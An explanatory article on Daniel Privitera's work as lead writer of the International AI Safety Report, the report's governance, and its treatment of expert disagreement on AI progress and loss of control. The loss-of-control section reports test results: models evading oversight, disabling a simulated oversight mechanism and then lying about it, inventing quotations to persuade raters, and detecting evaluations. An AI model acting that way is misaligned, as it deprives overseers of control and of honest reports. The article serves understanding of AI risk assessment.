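# Daniel Privitera on writing the International AI Safety Report amid expert disagreement

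## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what was Privitera's part in it?

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind today's chatbots. Independent researchers write the report with the support of about 30 governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Daniel Privitera, who runs a think tank in Berlin, was lead writer of the interim report and the first full report. The lead writer directs the drafting and combines the contributors' sections into one text.

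The report is an evidence synthesis, meaning that its writers collect and weigh existing research rather than run their own experiments. It sets out what specialists know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. Experts often have no consensus on advanced AI. They disagree about timelines (estimates of when AI will reach given levels of capability) and about the chances of loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that its own contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

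### What the governments asked for

In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, in which they promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day. On the second day the chair of the summit announced the first step, an international, independent report. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the 29 countries at the summit and the European Union had agreed to support it. The UK had commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to chair the report.

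Bengio's team was asked only to summarise the best existing research on AI capabilities and risks and identify where more research was most needed, without producing new material. It was to inform policymakers but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. It had to publish before the next summit, which turned out to leave about six months. The summit chair gave no reason for the ban on recommendations, but it may have been that China, the United States and the European Union were all at Bletchley and regulate AI in very different ways.

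In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the commissioned report. The most important rule for the writers is that reports "should clearly state where expert consensus exists", acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. Another rule allows the writers to cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for peer review.

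The report is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarises climate science for governments, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The comparison fits the report's purpose better than its sources, because climate scientists had decades of measurements to summarise, while the literature Bengio's team worked from was so new that the rules had to allow unreviewed papers.

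Because this literature is thin, governments face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full report, call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early on an AI risk, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. A synthesis can show policymakers how much evidence there is on each risk and where the gaps are, but it cannot remove the dilemma.

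### Who makes it

The description of the division of labour is based mostly on the 2024 rules, and the head counts below come from the list of contributors to the January 2025 report.

| Body | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Yoshua Bengio) | 1 | Carries ultimate responsibility, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and decides on scope and wording |
| Scientific lead (Sören Mindermann) | 1 | Oversees the scientific side and takes enquiries about the content |
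| Lead writer (Daniel Privitera) | 1 | Directs the drafting and joins the sections into one text |
| Writing group | 28 | Drafts the sections |
| Senior advisers | 32 | Give the writers direction, advice and support |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | Comments on drafts and advises the chair; 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate its members |
| Secretariat | 10 | Runs the administration, convenes the panel and collates its comments |

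Without the secretariat, the column adds up to 96, the number of experts that Bengio gives. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, rounds this up to 100, and the MIT Media Lab's page *International AI Safety Report* has "over 100". Mila makes a more consequential mistake in the launch notice, describing all 96 as nominees of governments and international bodies. Only the 33 on the panel, about a third of the total, were nominated this way. Bengio appointed the writers and the senior advisers, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

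Companies and civil society groups also read drafts, though they do not count towards the 96. In 2025, the industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND.

Most of the secretariat works inside the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and a few members work at Mila. The UK government has agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for it.

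### The editions, and Privitera's changing title

The interim report appeared in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. An Australian policy library lists it under Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, with 75 contributing experts. Privitera presumably comes first there because he heads the list of 16 writers in Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), where he is listed as "lead writer". Mindermann, a researcher at Mila, is listed there as "scientific coordinator". By December 2024, Mindermann's title was "scientific lead" in the version that circulates as Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*.

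Under the UK's rules, a second report was expected in the last quarter of 2024. It came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and ran to 229 pages before the references, compared with 90 in the interim report. The contributors added a discussion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and reorganised the material for policymakers, with more attention to gaps in the evidence. Privitera now had his own heading in the list of contributors, directly below Mindermann's.

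By then the text was already slightly out of date, because the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared early results for a model called o3, which did significantly better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

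In his foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio conceded that a yearly volume could not keep pace with the field. That report was the first of two Key Updates, short reports that cover developments between the yearly editions. It came out in October 2025 and covered advances in capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

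The second full report came out on 3 February 2026, according to *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Over 100 experts guided the report, which was ready for that month's summit in India. At 156 pages before the references, it was shorter than its predecessor because Bengio and colleagues had confined it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 report had covered.

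By the time of the first Key Update, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, had taken over from Privitera as lead writers. The contributor lists differ slightly on his role in the meantime. The 2026 report lists him as "Special Adviser to the Chair" for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant to the team from July. Mindermann has a similar entry as scientific adviser. Both Key Updates, however, list the two men in the writing group, each as "Interim Lead 2026".

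The two labels probably describe the same job. An interim lead for 2026 would have got the new edition under way until the permanent lead writers could take charge, which matches the dates of the planning phase. But neither Key Update explains the term, and it would be a mistake to take it to mean that he led the writing of the 2026 report. Loose biographies add to the confusion. Bitkom's *Daniel Privitera*, a speaker profile from the German digital industry association, still describes him in the present tense as "a lead writer", although its conference took place in September 2025.

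### What a lead writer does

The 2024 rules set out duties for the chair, the writing group, the senior advisers, the panel and the secretariat, but not for a lead writer or scientific lead. The duties of those two roles have to be inferred from how the rest of the team operated.

Specialists drafted the parts they knew. Tobin South, then at MIT, led the 2025 report's two sections on privacy, one on risks and one on technical methods, according to the MIT Media Lab, and his colleague Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the section on technical safeguards in the 2026 edition. The 2025 text had 28 writers, who would have had different styles, habits of hedging and ideas of what counts as strong evidence. Two sections might well describe the same uncertainty in incompatible words. The hard part of joining sections is making the wording consistent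 without making the experts appear to agree, since the rules require disagreement to show.

Bengio and colleagues describe how outside specialists review early drafts of the 2026 edition. The team then combines the drafts into a consolidated version, which goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". A lead writer therefore helps decide which objections change the text, though under the 2024 rules the final decision belonged to Bengio.

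The 2026 team spread this work over more people. It had three chapter leads and four "core writers" between its two lead writers and the wider writing group. The 2025 list has only Mindermann and Privitera above the 28. That suggests Privitera did more of the joining himself than either of his successors had to, although a list of contributors is a poor guide to who did what.

The 2025 report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair or any individual in the writing group, and under the rules all contributors share the credit. So although Privitera led the writing, a sentence in the report about loss of control is not evidence of what Privitera thinks about it.

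### Privitera, the KIRA Center and the public record

Privitera founded and directs the KIRA Center (Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, or Center for AI Risks and Impacts), a small non-profit think tank in Berlin. It has been listed in the German parliament's lobby register since January 2024, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Implisense's company directory entry, *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*, reproduces the center's stated purposes, which include educating the public about the dangers that advanced AI may pose to democracy and about strategies for developing it safely.

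Privitera was also a doctoral candidate at Oxford when the report began. His KIRA colleague Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*, was in the report's writing group in 2025 and was a core writer in 2026.

Privitera was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Drafting such a code means deciding what developers should do, whereas the International AI Safety Report's writers are not allowed to make recommendations.

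He has said little in public about how the writing went, and there appears to be no extended interview, talk or podcast, in English or German, in which he describes it. The material under his own name is mainly about policy: an interview on EU regulation three weeks after Bletchley, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023); an opinion piece with his KIRA colleague Anton Leicht, Privitera and Leicht's *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (2024); and a conference keynote in Berlin, Bitkom's *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (2025). Clare, by contrast, discussed the second report with Casper on the CSIS podcast a week after its release. For the two texts that Privitera led, most evidence about the drafting comes from the texts themselves, the official rules and what colleagues have said.

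## What has Privitera himself said about disagreement over AI risk?

Privitera has publicly discussed disagreement over AI most fully in an essay he and Bengio wrote for TIME in autumn 2023, when the Bletchley summit was held. The essay is about policy, not how to write a scientific assessment. Most of what he has published since argues for particular measures in Germany and the EU, and mentions expert disagreement only in passing.

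### Three values beneath the policy fight

In the TIME essay, Privitera and Bengio trace rival proposals for AI policy to three values: progress, safety and democratic participation. Roughly speaking, people who want few restrictions on developers care about what AI could do for medicine or the economy, and people who want strict ones worry about harm. Others worry mainly that a handful of companies will make all the decisions.

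Privitera and Bengio then argue that the three values need not conflict, so a person can hold all three and a government can look for policies that serve them all. They call their own package of such policies a "Beneficial AI Roadmap".

As an invented example, suppose a government pays universities to work out how to make AI models more reliable, and the universities publish what they find. Companies can then sell products that customers trust, and the public suffers fewer accidents. People outside the companies, including voters and regulators, can also use the knowledge. Someone from any of the three camps could support the spending without giving anything up.

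The argument works well for resolving disputes in which each side has misread the other. If people calling for safety tests and people calling for new medicines all want both, they have less to fight about than they thought. But even if values need not conflict, they may still conflict quite often. Six months of testing before a release delays use by six months, whatever the testers value. A government that finds a few measures that serve all three values still has to decide what to do about a measure that serves two and damages the third.

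Disputes about facts are harder to resolve. Two ministers might weigh progress, safety and participation identically, but one expects AI that people could lose control of within three years, and the other expects it in thirty years, if ever. If someone proposed requiring companies to get a licence to train the largest models, the first minister would see a short delay that protects against a disaster, while the second would see a delay that has no benefit. They already share the same values, so they could only reach agreement through better evidence or a policy that both could accept whichever forecast turned out to be right.

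The International AI Safety Report deals with this second kind of dispute. Its writers could not recommend policies, so they did not need to reconcile anyone's values.

### Strict rules for the strongest models

On 24 November 2023, Table.Media published an interview with Privitera on the AI Act. Talks between the European Parliament, the member states and the European Commission had just broken off, with negotiators unable to agree whether the act should cover foundation models and general-purpose AI at all. The headline quoted Privitera's answer: "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models".

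Both of the imaginary ministers might accept this policy, because only a few large companies will have paid for the precaution if the danger is small, and the rules will already apply to the models most likely to cause it if it is real. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which models count as the strongest, and keep deciding as weaker ones catch up.

KIRA was lobbying on the same question. According to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, KIRA wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI as well as the narrow systems, such as driver assistance, that the EU had first designed it for. It asked for binding transparency and evaluation duties, and it wanted the companies that provide the models to be responsible for meeting them, not just the companies that use the models. The negotiators agreed on a draft with such duties in December 2023, and KIRA then urged the German government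 to vote for it in the EU Council.

In the same month, Bengio put his views on AI risk to a US Senate forum. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, thanks Privitera, Mindermann and eleven others for their feedback. Privitera may have commented on the draft without agreeing with it, so the statement doesn't show what he thought. The acknowledgement does show that the report's future chair, scientific lead and lead writer were in touch over policy work about a month after Bletchley.

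### Germany's missing institute

Privitera's next known article, written with Leicht, came out on 21 October 2024. The two complained that Germany showed far too little of the determination of other countries, which were quickly setting up AI security authorities, hiring technical talent and convening expert committees. They thought the matter urgent because Germany still had to implement the AI Act.

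The complaint about the state's ability to judge AI holds up fairly well whichever experts are right about the risks, because even a government that doubts the warnings needs staff who can tell whether those doubts are justified.

The following spring, KIRA turned the complaint into a specific proposal, written by Fox and Leicht (2025). *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute") proposed a national institute that would spot new trends in AI early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-enabled threats. It would not regulate. Fox and Leicht argued that AI companies would more readily trust a body that only advised, and they pointed to the UK's institute, which expected to spend about €60 million a year. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and three ministries.

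Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute. They trace the decision to a commitment Germany made at the Seoul summit in 2024, so it would be rash to credit KIRA.

### Eighteen months of progress

Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, Cristina Vanberghen of Yerevan State University published *Global Insights on AI Safety*, a commentary on the International AI Safety Report, in Modern Diplomacy. According to Vanberghen, Privitera noted that AI models went from "random guessing" to "PhD-level expertise" in programming, scientific reasoning and other fields within 18 months. She puts the two phrases in quotation marks but doesn't mention when or where he used them, and the rest of the sentence is in her own words.

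Random guessing is a natural starting point on a multiple-choice test, where guessing among four answers gets about a quarter of them right, but it makes little sense for programming, because a program written at random will almost never run. The remark therefore probably began as a description of scores on science questions, and he or Vanberghen may have added programming when condensing it.

The remark is also about the past, so experts who disagree about timelines can accept all the test scores and still disagree about whether the next 18 months will bring as much progress. They can also disagree about how much of a scientist's job a model that answers hard exam questions can do. In Vanberghen's paraphrase, Privitera takes no side on either point.

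### The 2025 writings on German AI policy

In July 2025, Privitera and Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, published *Eine Strategie für das KI-Zeitalter* ("A strategy for the AI age"), a leading article in the German economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*. They write that specialists consider it possible that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will emerge within a few years (Privitera and Schnitzer, 2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people in almost all cognitive areas.

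"Possible" is cautious enough that many sceptics could accept it. Later in the article, though, Privitera and Schnitzer write as though AGI's arrival were settled, discussing which German strengths could be valuable "in the age of AGI" and the new risks that come with AGI's progress. They leave out the specialists who expect it much later or doubt that current methods will produce it. That is normal in a two-page leader meant to persuade, but the 2024 rules would not have allowed it in the International AI Safety Report.

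Their priorities are more computing capacity, better use of Germany's industrial strengths, and stronger state leadership, including a national AI Security Institute. They give disinformation and AI-assisted cyberattacks as examples of the new risks, and warn separately that hostile states could steal models from badly protected data centres. They do not mention loss of control, one of the most disputed risks in the field.

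On 16 September 2025 Privitera gave a 20-minute keynote in Berlin, "Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe". Bitkom lists it without a summary, but the title suggests he was still discussing the same theme.

A longer study followed in October, and it handles uncertainty better than the leader does. Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* ("AI data centres in Germany"), estimate that Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI computing capacity. How much it needs, they say, depends on what it wants, and they work out three strategies up to the end of 2028. They count in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

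| Strategy | Capacity needed (H100 equivalents) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in some areas of business and administration | 850,000 | 0.8 GW |
| Use AI in all areas | 3.4 million | 3.4 GW |
| Use AI in all areas and also train frontier models in Germany | 6 million | 5.9 GW |

The choice between the rows is a question of ambition, which Fox and colleagues leave to the government. The numbers in the rows are estimates that other researchers can check. The TIME essay depends on a similar distinction between values and facts. The study also lists the drawbacks of domestic capacity, such as the billions it would cost and software clumsier than what the big American cloud companies offer.

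It still relies on a contested forecast. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that some people in Germany think even the planned "AI gigafactory", with its 100,000 chips, is too big. They reply that the largest clusters announced elsewhere would be at least 50 times bigger, and that Germany is unlikely to build too much even if it speeds up a lot. But the size of foreign clusters shows what other investors expect, and those investors could be wrong. If demand for AI grew much more slowly than the study assumes, Germany could end up with expensive, half-empty buildings.

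### An advocate as lead writer

In 2024, Privitera was leading a report that could not recommend anything while running a think tank that lobbied for particular rules. His article with Leicht appeared about six weeks before writing ended on the first full report. Nobody seems to have criticised him for this in print, so what follows is an analysis of the public record, not an account of an actual dispute.

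A lead writer who holds a policy position could slant a synthesis without writing anything false. When he joins the sections, he can affect which finding opens a paragraph, how much space a dissenting study gets and which of two hedges is kept. Reviewers are more likely to catch a wrong number than a slightly lopsided emphasis. KIRA also had a stake in the subject, because its case for binding rules depends on general-purpose AI being risky enough to need them. Two of the three people KIRA names as its lobbyists in the German Bundestag's register, Privitera and Fox, worked on the 2025 text.

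The report's prestige can also lend authority to the advocacy. The *Wirtschaftsdienst* leading article introduces Privitera as lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Authors routinely mention their best-known job, and he and Schnitzer never cite the report in support of their proposals. But a hurried official could still think that the report's experts had called for more German data centres.

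Several facts count against this. In the abstract of the 2025 report, Bengio states that 100 AI experts contributed and "collectively had full discretion over the report's content". Privitera was only one of them. Specialists drafted the sections, and the outside readers included companies that would have to obey any strict rules. The report is also barred from making recommendations, so a writer who wants tougher rules for the strongest models cannot ask for them there.

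Readers who want to take KIRA's interests into account can also check them in the Deutscher Bundestag's lobby register. According to the register, KIRA spent between €110,000 and €120,000 on lobbying in 2025, equal to roughly two-thirds of the donations it received. Its largest donor was the GTR Foundation. It took no public grants above €10,000 and did not lobby on behalf of clients. These figures are for the year after the first full report was written, but KIRA was already in the register before the interim report came out.

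Barring everyone with a view on policy would also have been impractical. It would have excluded Bengio, who had given his policy views to the US Senate forum.

But Bengio's final say on the wording, as chair, was a weaker safeguard than it looks. He had written the TIME essay with Privitera, his lead writer, so he was poorly placed to check any leanings they shared. The contributors best placed to correct such leanings were those who disagreed with both men, whether sceptical senior advisers, company reviewers or panel members from governments with other priorities.

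It is unclear which way Privitera's advocacy would have pushed the report. An alarming report might help his case for strict rules but complicate his case for Germany to build several times more computing capacity. Both positions assume that AI will keep becoming more capable quickly. If his policy work influenced the report, it more likely affected the passages on the pace of progress than those on how dangerous AI is.

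## How does the report present what experts disagree about?

The 2024 rules required the writers to show where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The writers did this in much the same way in the two editions Privitera led and in the 2026 edition, by setting out what nobody contests, then the rival views with the evidence for each, and then the research that is still missing. The sections on how fast AI will improve and on loss of control are good examples, and the wording of both changed between editions.

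| Topic | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely"; others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely | Progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and both expert opinion and the evidence support each possibility | By 2030, anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration, with "little expert consensus" on which is most likely |
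| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to mitigate | Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it severe enough to deserve attention | Some experts think even human extinction is plausible; others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the danger |

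### How fast will AI improve?

The phrase "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" appears in both of Privitera's editions, but with a different meaning in each. In the interim report, Bengio writes that experts "variously support" the three possibilities. In the 2025 edition, Bengio adds that the available evidence supports each one too. This is a stronger claim because it means an official could not settle the matter by ignoring the experts and reading the studies.

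The 2025 edition reports no disagreement about past growth. The computing power that developers used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. Growth at this rate also looked technically feasible until about 2030, if companies kept paying for it. The experts disagreed about whether the extra computing power would overcome AI's remaining faults, such as unreliability on long tasks. Some thought it would, and others thought this would take new ideas.

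The experts who trust in more computing power rely on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training resources and performance. These have held as training computation grew by factors of a million to a billion. Models have also overcome earlier limits quickly. On MATH, a test of mathematical word problems, scores rose from around 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later.

Sceptics reply that scaling laws are patterns in past data that may not continue, and that high scores may partly reflect memorised answers. Models can also fail in ways that people would not. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was Germany's ninth chancellor may still be unable to name the ninth chancellor. Sceptics think that systems built with deep learning, the method behind current AI, lack common sense and an understanding of cause and effect. If they are right, progress may have to wait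 for a conceptual breakthrough, which could take many years to turn into better products.

Either side could cite one experiment in Bengio's 2025 edition, in which researchers gave AI agents and expert engineers the same AI research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the engineers did better when both had eight or more. Bengio lists AI's effect on the speed of AI research among the gaps, since few people had studied it.

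In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replaced the three adverbs with four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, each with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI does some tasks quickly that take people hours, but people still have to check its work.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. AI is a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but struggles to learn new skills.
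- Progress continues, as it did for decades with computer chips. AI completes many professional tasks that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did from 2000 to 2020. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

An official can plan for these scenarios more easily than for "extremely rapidly". Bengio and colleagues don't give probabilities for them, but they do give forecasts on narrower questions. One was whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, put it at 8%.

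The figures in the International AI Safety Report 2026 are not always consistent. The report says in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the trend lasts. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and about 3,000 after five, so the two figures may start from different years.

### Could people lose control?

All three editions state that AI at the time of writing lacked the capabilities to escape human control, but the definition of losing control became stricter. In the interim report, Bengio describes a society that can no longer "meaningfully constrain" AI, which could include many ordinary regulatory failures. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues described cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

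The International AI Safety Report also splits the question of whether humans could lose control of AI into parts. The 2025 edition asks whether future AI will be able to undermine human control, and then whether it would do so. The 2026 edition also asks whether people will deploy it where it could do serious damage, such as in energy grids or with permission to run its own code. This is helpful because two experts may both think the risk is small for different reasons. One may doubt that AI will ever be capable enough, and the other may trust companies to restrict it.

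The evidence on capabilities grew between the editions. An outside organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 found it capable of simple "scheming", meaning that it could pursue a goal by evading oversight. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described laboratory tests in which some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But the report also noted that agents still lost track of long tasks, and that models which behaved like this usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

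The evidence on whether AI would use such capabilities is harder to interpret. In one study that Bengio cites, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to make its summaries more convincing instead of more accurate, and some contained made-up quotations. There is also a mathematical argument that AI pursuing almost any goal would do better without an overseer who might interfere. Bengio objects that some of the key models behind this argument rest on the false assumption that AI is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. Human feedback has also made AI much less likely to produce offensive outputs, so training can correct some bad behaviour.

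The most useful sentence about loss of control in the 2025 edition may be the one that ties the risk to the pace of progress. Bengio writes that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that AI will become capable enough for loss of control within several years, but that otherwise this is unlikely. A reader who expects slow progress can therefore worry less about the near future without first deciding whether AI would turn against its overseers.

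Bengio's list of missing research includes work on which capabilities loss of control would require, and on whether AI becomes easier or harder to align with human intentions as it improves. He wants independent evaluators to collect some of this evidence, because companies have a financial interest in what they find about their own products. The 2026 edition adds that it is hard to say how capable a model would have to be to justify mandatory precautions.

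### Deciding without a settled answer

The evidence dilemma links these open questions to government decisions. AI can change faster than researchers can study it. Bengio's example is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for solid data would have gone through a year of compromised exams first.

The two full editions balance the dilemma differently. In 2025, Bengio wrote that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could make it impossible to limit the harm at all. This makes waiting sound worse, since a wasted precaution usually does less harm than an irreversible mistake. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that early measures could themselves do harm and become entrenched, which gives cautious supporters and opponents of regulation about equal reason to hesitate.

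Like the two imaginary ministers, officials can look for measures that make sense under each forecast. They can also decide in advance what new evidence should change the plan. Bengio describes early warning systems in which evidence of a risk triggers specific precautions. Under other schemes, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it.

Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that can copy itself to new servers without help. The rule would protect people who expect this capability next year, and people who think no model will ever have it should expect the rule to impose very little burden. They might still argue about how to test for the capability, and the test might not work. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at detecting when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until after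 release. Bengio had already warned in 2025 that if progress is extremely rapid and AI tends to hide its misalignment, waiting for clear evidence might leave too little time to prepare.

### Findings that arrive late

The 2025 edition came out almost eight weeks after its writers stopped work. OpenAI announced its o3 results during those weeks, and Bengio left the text unchanged but added a note in his own name. Daggers beside the affected findings, including those on the pace of progress and the evidence dilemma, refer readers to the note.

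The note is more personal than the rest of the volume. Bengio writes that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. They also suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits by giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. He cautioned that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests, and none that would confirm or rule out major new risks. Bengio could write the note quickly because he wrote it alone, but for the same reason it does not carry the authority of 96 contributors.

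The Key Updates made this kind of correction more collaborative. In the first, Bengio and colleagues thank five named specialists for their comments. The 2026 edition added a page of key developments since the previous report and an update in each section. The writers used evidence from before December 2025, so there was still a gap before the volume came out in February.

### Two ways to use numbers

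Climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Very likely" means a probability of 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "very unlikely" 0–10%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree on it.

This would have helped with one of the lead writer's problems, which was that the 28 contributors might each mean something different by "likely". The 2025 section on loss of control uses "likely" and "modest-likelihood" without numbers, so two ministers could read the same sentence and get very different ideas of the danger.

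But a calibrated term works best when experts broadly agree. Suppose a third of them put the chance of some disaster at 1%, a third at 10% and a third at 70%. The average is 27%, which counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, even though a third of the experts think the disaster is likely. A sentence describing the three groups would be less precise but would represent the experts' views more accurately.

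In a Delphi study, the organisers ask a panel of experts for numerical estimates, show everyone the anonymous results and reasons, let them revise their estimates, and report the numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, but the panellists rated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

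For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

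With business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it was above 10% for only five, though it stayed above 5% for all 24. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, which fell to 12% with precautions. For misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, precautions lowered the average from about 17% to 9%.

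These results give a government information that the International AI Safety Report does not, such as how worried the panel was and how much it thought precautions would help. At least six of the 2026 edition's writers, including two of its chapter leads, also co-wrote the study, so they have tried both methods.

The survey's numbers have limitations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Their definition of catastrophe covers both a very expensive accident and a million deaths. The averages also hide sharp differences over how likely the worst outcomes are, and they write that "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves" this kind of disagreement.

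### Is a list of views enough?

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who was in the writing group for all three editions, argued in 2025 that synthesis is different from forming a consensus. This matters because a government could easily mistake a report with 96 contributors for an agreement among them. Experts can all approve a fair description of their dispute and still disagree as much as before. Even a method that encourages them to reconsider may not bring agreement, since the Delphi panellists read one another's reasons twice and still disagreed about catastrophe.

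Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who joined the writing group for the 2025 edition, has in effect replied that describing where experts disagree is useful in itself. The section on the pace of progress supports him. A research funder who reads it learns that much of the dispute depends on whether more computing power will make AI reliable on long tasks, and can pay for studies of that question.

The International AI Safety Report rarely says how many experts hold each view. "Some consider it implausible" could refer to half the field or to a few professors. Readers with no other information may give every view equal weight, which is itself a judgement and may be a bad one. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether the report is fair to both sides.

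The report only partly solves the problem of how to present expert disagreement. Counting how many experts hold each view would require a representative sample, and nobody agrees on who belongs in one. Giving more weight to people with a good forecasting record can mean losing technical knowledge. Saeri and colleagues needed that knowledge to tell 24 risks apart, so they chose specialists over proven forecasters and accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less accurate. The report's writers give the evidence for each side so that patient readers can weigh the arguments instead of the people making them, but ministers seldom have the patience to do this. The 2026 forecasts partly address this problem. Bengio says in his foreword that the scenarios and forecasts are there to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes.

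### How the ranges fared

The 2025 edition's forecast that AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" held up easily because it ruled out almost nothing. A year later, Bengio and colleagues judged that progress had largely matched the rapid trajectories. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

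The forecasts in the 2026 edition are easier to test than the 2025 range, which hardly any result could show to be too low or too high. In one 2026 forecast, experts saw a 50% chance of AI reaching 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Readers can compare such a forecast with actual test scores and adjust their other expectations if it was wrong.

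Experts' views on loss of control are harder to check because no test score corresponds to them. Between the two full editions, models in tests got better at planning and undermining oversight, which gave the worried experts more to cite. But Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether such abilities would lead to a real risk of losing control.

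## Who had the last word on the text, the experts or the governments?

Bengio, as chair, had the last word, rather than the governments or the experts as a group. The UK government's 2024 rules give the chair the final decision on the content, "including wording in the final version". Governments influence the text mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. Its members can comment on drafts, argue for changes and record objections, but they cannot veto a sentence.

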